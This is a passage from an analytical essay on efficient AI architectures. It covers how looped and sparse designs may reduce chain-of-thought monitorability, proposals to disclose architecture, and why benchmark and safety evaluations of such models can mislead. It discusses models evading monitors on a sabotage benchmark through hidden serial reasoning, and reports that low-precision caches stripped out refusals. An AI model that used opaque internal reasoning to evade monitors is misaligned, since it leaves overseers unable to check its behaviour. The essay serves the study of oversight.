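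Pachocki's statement about architecture covers the general decline in monitorability, while the system card's covers only controllability. In the card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the change in controllability, but it makes no such claim about shorter reasoning or the ability to answer without reasoning. However, the card reports that controllability rose together with that ability, so the causes of the two changes may be hard to separate.

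According to the business news site Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the loss of transparency to architectural decisions as well as to growing capability, training methods and efforts to save compute. The article is a brief second-hand summary and doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed. It also reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so controllability is at best an indirect measure of risk.

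Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the decline is unclear but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. That seems right, though the case for depth is strongest for Astra's ability to answer without written reasoning, where the size of the jump roughly fits the added depth, and weakest for controllability, where the trend started earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects further, because that would take two models with the same training and different depths.

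### Turning up the loop count

Many of the researchers who accepted Pachocki's figure for Astra still worried about its successors. Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. Making a standard transformer deeper means training a new, more expensive model, but the developer of a looped model might be able to train it cheaply with a few loops and then add more with little or no fine-tuning.

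The 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 shows that this can work, since it could use 64 loops after training even though it rarely ran that many during training. Raschka reports that its score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance in mathematics and programming kept improving with more. Mathematics and programming are closer to the kinds of task where a long hidden calculation would matter.

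Other evidence suggests that high loop counts are not very attractive. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. The 20-billion-parameter Loopie, one of the largest published looped models, uses only two loops. The essay on Astra's architecture includes a literature survey that describes a smaller model whose performance fell between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a stabilised version trained with up to twelve. An AI model wrote that survey, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. The author guesses that Astra has three or four loops.

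Developers do have a reason to use at least a few passes. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice and adjusted the rest to keep compute per token, total parameters and cache size about the same. Looping reduced the training compute needed for a given loss by an estimated 7 to 18%. This is far below the 50 to 90% that Kahn cites for looped models in general, but large enough to matter in an expensive training run. The saving came from two passes, so it gives no reason to expect developers to use hundreds.

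It is also uncertain how much a higher setting would weaken oversight. In a rough calculation that the essay cites, Joey Yudelson estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one sabotage benchmark. By that estimate, the depth that Pachocki described would make a small difference, but a model with ten times as many loops could be a serious problem. No published model is near frontier size, so published models don't show whether one with that many loops would perform well at that scale.

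### Proposals to disclose architecture

Adler's red line was never a firm rule. The closest written version is advice in the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body co-founded by OpenAI. The brief recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks, until tools for reading a model's internal activity offer similar insight. Because of that qualifier, a company could argue that the advice doesn't apply when looping makes its models more efficient.

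A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose instead. Its main measure is opaque serial depth, and companies would regularly report the range of depths across all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. These would include internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily before building its main model around it.

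Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but would not necessarily see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents exchange internal vectors, which a depth figure could largely fail to reflect.

The proposal includes a test that would help with the dispute over Astra. A company would measure how much a new design or training method improves a model's abilities without written reasoning, and compare that with how much it improves the model's overall abilities. If both rose in line with the historical trend, general capability would be enough to explain the result. If abilities without written reasoning rose disproportionately, that would point to something specific about the method. Outside experts would review this and other evidence on monitorability about every six months. Each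 company would also publish a policy on how it trades monitorability against performance.

Developers could also disclose the results of monitoring while keeping the architecture secret. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, which cover how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them. It also proposes giving third parties access to chains of thought. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses the full set.

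Unlike depth, such indicators would detect a decline caused by training, but only after the model exists. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion about reasoning in internal vectors, one participant argues for commitments on both monitorability and architecture. They prefer publishing monitorability results to requiring a minimum score, which companies might game or fight over.

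OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not say what the limit is. Pachocki's figure for depth remains the most specific public information about Astra's architecture, and no outside body has verified it.

Verification through employees would depend on whether they felt free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff who, according to Understanding AI, had raised concerns about the legibility of its models. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability and had publicly backed Pachocki's statement about depth. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.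 The researchers dispute this, and Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to how they had communicated with outside safety organisations.

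## Whether existing evaluations remain valid for efficient models

Outsiders often know little about a model's architecture, so they rely on testing the model. Evaluators usually give it a set of prompts, score the answers and treat the result as a property of the model. This works if the tests exercise the parts of the design that might fail, the deployed system matches the tested one, repeating the tests would give similar results, and the evaluators spend about as much per task as users will. Efficient designs make all four conditions harder to meet.

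### Short tests and chained steps

The most common long-context test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model to find it. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, says this typically tests direct word matching. An indexer should do well at that, because the question and the needle often share unusual words. Real tasks tend to require connecting several facts. For example, answering a question about a supplier's liability may require reading a definition, then a schedule, then an amendment that replaces part of the schedule.

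Suppose selection finds the needed passage 98% of the time. A task with ten independent steps then succeeds 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time, and one with fifty steps 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, the success rates would be 95% and 78%. The gap of 1.5 points on single facts grows to 13 points at ten steps and 41 at fifty. A single-fact test with 100 prompts could easily miss the original gap, since its standard error at 98% is 1.4 points.

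The steps of a real task aren't independent. An agent may notice that something is missing and search again, which helps if the design keeps old tokens in the cache. Some steps are also harder than others. *Double-P* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens attention heads need to read to capture 95% of their attention weight. In a retrieval test on 8,000-token texts, a fixed budget equal to the average requirement was too small for more than 20% of heads. Missing attention weight doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but an average success rate is a poor guide to performance on a long task if a few of its steps are much harder than the rest.

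Tests that require a model to retrieve several facts from a long text can also mislead. Subquadratic, a startup that sells long-context models, used one such test, MRCR v2, during development. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues report in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the versions with the best MRCR scores were not consistently the best at analysing code repositories and contracts, and that in some runs raising the score made those abilities worse. Scores on RULER, another long-context test, tracked those abilities better. This evidence is only suggestive because the company's own staff scored the practical tasks, but a developer has little reason to invent a flaw in a test on which its model did well.

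Evaluators could separate the effects of input length and the number of linked facts by varying one while holding the other fixed. Safety tests need the same controls, because short harmful requests don't test how well a model selects relevant information from a long input.

### The tested model and the deployed one

An operator can change the selection budget, trim the cache, lower the numerical precision or alter the number of loops without retraining the model. Some of these changes greatly affect safety. In the low-precision cache experiments, for example, the model lost most of its refusals. With open-weight models, the operator can be any company that rents out hardware. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts may fine-tune a model, rewrite prompts, add safety layers or quietly send requests to a related version.

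Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 services that all offered gpt-oss-120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI.

| Measure | Lowest service | Highest service |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Longest context with at least 90% accuracy | 90,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |

The six services running 8-bit versions averaged 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 running 16-bit versions, and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test. Simple checks with general exam questions showed no difference. The exact size of the AIME gap is uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems and the paper gives the largest difference as both 9.5 and 12.5 points. The variation in usable context matters more for efficient attention, because a model that passes a test at 120,000 tokens on one service may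 fail it on another.

Comparing outputs can reveal a changed version with fewer resources than rerunning benchmarks. Gao and colleagues gave each service 1,024 fixed prompts and compared its probabilities for each next token with those of a reference service. On a scale where 100 means identical, the 16-bit services averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit ones 92.1. *DiFR* (2025) applied a similar method to five services offering Llama 3.1 8B and also found large differences, but warns that some may come from harmless choices, such as a different template for formatting conversations. A mismatch means the old test results may not apply, but it doesn't establish that the new version is worse.

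Developers have found such problems in their own models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, traced many poor scores on other companies' services to wrong sampling settings, then found widespread, subtler differences. Moonshot now publishes a set of checks that takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-chip servers. One check lets the model write up to 98,304 tokens on AIME problems, because long outputs expose cache errors and precision losses that short tests miss. In a simpler case, reported by the programmer Simon Willison in August 2025, Microsoft attributed a low score on its Azure service to old software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran everything at the medium setting.

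Sparse attention adds a component that can fail separately. In November 2025 DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp had mishandled token positions in this component, the indexer, which could reduce performance. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance and How a Simple RoPE Fix Restored It* links the error to a test at 128,000 tokens in which V3.2-Exp found one item among many similar ones only 12.5% of the time, compared with 81.25% for its full-attention predecessor. The account is second-hand and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 16 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The error would have had no effect on texts under 2,048 tokens, which the layer reads in full, so checking the installation with short questions would not have revealed it.

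### Results that change between runs

Evaluators often set a model's temperature to zero so that it always outputs the most likely next token. The same prompt should then give the same answer, but on a shared service the answer often varies.

A model's answer can depend on how busy the service is, because rounding errors depend on how numbers are grouped when they are added. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it down to 256 after each addition. But 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Software for running models processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may split long sums differently depending on the size of the batch.

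In a standard model, such tiny differences matter mainly when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Mixture of experts and learned selection add many more cut-offs where a near-tie can change the outcome. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has learned routers in 58 layers and indexers in 30, which makes 88 cut-offs per token, or 880,000 in an answer of 10,000 tokens. If rounding changed just one choice in a million, the chance of at least one change in such an answer would be about 59%. Most changes would probably be harmless, since the lowest-ranked expert or entry selected tends to carry little weight. But a single different word can change the rest of the answer, and an agent might then run a different command.

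In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

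*DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels that make results match bit for bit between training and use. This should also prevent the kind of mismatch in expert choices that had destabilised DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning. Evaluators can also replay a suspicious run exactly and change one thing at a time. However, a host with different software or lower precision can still get different results.

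Evaluators need reproducible runs to diagnose a failure, but they need varied runs to estimate how often it occurs. If a harmful action occurs in one run in 1,000, a test of 300 independent runs has a 74% chance of missing it. Replaying one run 300 times would reveal no more about the action's frequency than running it once.

### Cheaper attempts

A test result also depends on how much the evaluator spends. After DeepSeek cut its prices with V3.2-Exp, an evaluator could buy about 238 million output tokens for $100, up from about 60 million. More tokens can substitute for a larger model on some tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash reasons about as well as the larger V4-Pro when given a larger thinking budget, but still does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

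Repeated attempts can raise measured capability even faster. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 independent attempts, and a script can recognise success. With a budget for 50 attempts, the model has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once, and an evaluator would probably conclude that the task is out of reach. If the cost per attempt fell 13-fold in a year, which is Roodman's estimate for the cost of reaching a fixed score, the same budget would cover 650 attempts, and the same model would have a 48% chance. The calculation doesn't apply where each failure has consequences, as in an attack that alerts its target, or where the model never succeeds.

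Long inputs are also getting cheaper. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for the company's latest model, so a full prompt of 4 million tokens costs 40 cents. An evaluator who once gave a model excerpts from a code repository to save money may need to repeat the test with the whole repository. The most useful report would plot the score at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test hasn't established the model's maximum score.

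### The Subquadratic case

Subquadratic's launch of SubQ shows how several of these problems can arise together. *Introducing SubQ*, published in May 2026 by the company's chief executive (Dangel, 2026), presented SubQ as the first large language model whose compute grows only linearly with context length. It reported a research result at 12 million tokens, while other leading models stopped at about a million. It also gave two scores on MRCR v2, 83 for a research model that customers couldn't use and 65.9 for the production model. Only the production model's score had outside verification.

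Dangel called the design a ground-up rethinking of attention. The company later wrote in its technical report that it had converted an unnamed open-weight model by replacing the attention layers and training it further on long texts. This is a normal way to build a sparse model, but it makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. SubQ-1.1-Small scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and much of that ability presumably came from the original model. Without the original's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the conversion preserved that ability.

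Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that evaluates AI models, to check its claims. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, reviewed the key attention code and timed it against FlashAttention-2, a widely used implementation of full attention. Subquadratic's code was 56 times faster at a million tokens. Its running time grew 7.95-fold when the text became eight times longer, almost exactly in proportion.

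This is good evidence of linear growth up to a million tokens. A small quadratic term could still be present, but if it took 1% of the time at a million tokens, it would take only about 11% at 12 million. The evidence covers the speed of the attention code, not of the whole model. After Appen's tests, the business news site Verdict still described the claim of linear selection as unverified, and Subquadratic has not published how the selection works.

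The results on quality were more mixed. Appen tested the May model through the company's interface, without access to its weights. The model averaged 95.6% on RULER at 128,000 tokens and found single facts every time. On three increasingly hard tasks with several keys, it scored 96%, 83% and 68%. On MRCR at up to a million tokens, it scored 86.2% and tended to retrieve either all eight targets or none. These errors were clearly not independent, so the simple calculation for chained steps, which assumes independence, would mispredict the model's performance.

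*Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) describes Appen's second round, which included the needle test at 12 million tokens. The model found the needle in 49 of 50 samples (98%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to nearly 100%. Given that interval, the chance of succeeding at ten independent steps in a row could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%.

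It is also unclear which model achieved the result. Appen credits a "nano variant", while Ramirez and colleagues credit SubQ-1.1-Small. Their report is inconsistent about the score at the longest lengths, which is 100% in a caption but 98% in the text. These discrepancies may be simple mistakes, but an evaluator can't apply a result to a product without knowing which version produced it.

The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quotes former OpenAI researcher Will Depue, who thinks the company may have built something useful but says "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" that it solved the problem of quadratic attention. That was a fair reading of the tests, which support the speed claim and show good retrieval of single facts but don't show that the model reasons over 12 million tokens as well as full attention would. The conditional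 theorem by Haverbeck and colleagues, which also covers selectors that do a constant amount of work per token, is another reason for caution.

On 2 December 2026 the company released Savant, with a context of 4 million tokens. When Dotson (2026) asked why it didn't offer 12 million, co-founder Alex Whedon replied that customers needed time to adjust, since most had been limiting themselves to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens (*Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*). Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, with no competing model tested at that length. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin answering a prompt of a million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million, a 4.4-fold increase, again close to linear. These are the company's own figures, but Savant is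 generally available, so anyone can check them.

### Inspecting efficient models from the inside

If tests of behaviour can miss so much, evaluators might instead examine a model's internal activity, often with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a token's vector. All the efficient designs still pass such vectors from layer to layer, so probes should remain usable with adjustments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four parallel streams between layers instead of one, so a probe takes 28,672 numbers as input for each token. In a looped model, the same layer may represent things differently on each pass, so a probe trained on the second pass might fail on the eighth. If an operator adds loops after testing, some passes will have no probe.

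Compression makes it harder to trace which earlier tokens influenced an answer, because attention in a compressed layer can be traced only to an entry that blends several tokens. The merging weights are available, but each token has a separate weight for each of the entry's 512 numbers, so no single number gives the token's share. Learned selection makes tracing easier, because a layer's attention can't use a token that it didn't select, whereas full attention gives every token at least some weight.

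Even in linear attention, the influence of each token can still be calculated. For Gated DeltaNet, repeated substitution in the update rule gives the weight of token i in the output at token t:

w(t,i) = β_i k_iᵀ M_(i+1) ⋯ M_t q_t, where M_s = α_s (I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ)

Unlike ordinary attention weights, these can be negative and don't sum to one. Calculating them for one output token is practical, but calculating them for every token in a long text brings back the quadratic number of pairs that the design was meant to avoid.

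An inactive expert has no direct effect on the token being processed, which seems to make experts easier to study. But V4-Pro has more than 23,000 routed experts across its layers, and a test set may barely use some of them. The router's choices are also a poor guide to an expert's influence, as Marbut and colleagues found for refusal.

Sparsity in the weights themselves can make a model much easier to understand. In November 2025 OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study of small models trained on code with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models, and people could often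 follow them step by step.

The sparse weights that made these models readable also made them less capable for a given size, and the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the 49 billion parameters that V4-Pro uses for each token. So far, the sparsity that makes models efficient has little in common with the sparsity that makes them readable. V4-Pro, for example, uses only selected experts and tokens, but each expert is an ordinary dense network.

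### What evaluators should record

An evaluation report usually names the model and the date. For an efficient model, it should also describe the architecture and settings in enough detail for a later reader to judge whether the results still apply.

| Record | Test again when |
|---|---|
| Attention type in each layer, and how many tokens or entries it reads at each tested length | The selection budget changes, or users exceed the tested length |
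| Precision of the weights, cache and indexer, and any rule for deleting tokens | The operator lowers precision or trims the cache |
| Number of active experts and of loops, including the highest setting available | Either number changes |
| Host, software version, sampling settings, and whether the kernels are batch-invariant | The model moves to another host or its software changes |
| Tokens, attempts and money spent per task | Prices fall enough to allow a much larger budget |
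| Output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts | A later check no longer matches |

Developers of closed models may not want to publish the first three items, but they could give them to an outside evaluator in confidence. The evaluator could then publish the lengths and settings for which the results hold. Where the service returns token probabilities, others could use the fixed prompts to detect many later changes without learning anything about the design. Some of these prompts should be longer than the selection budget.
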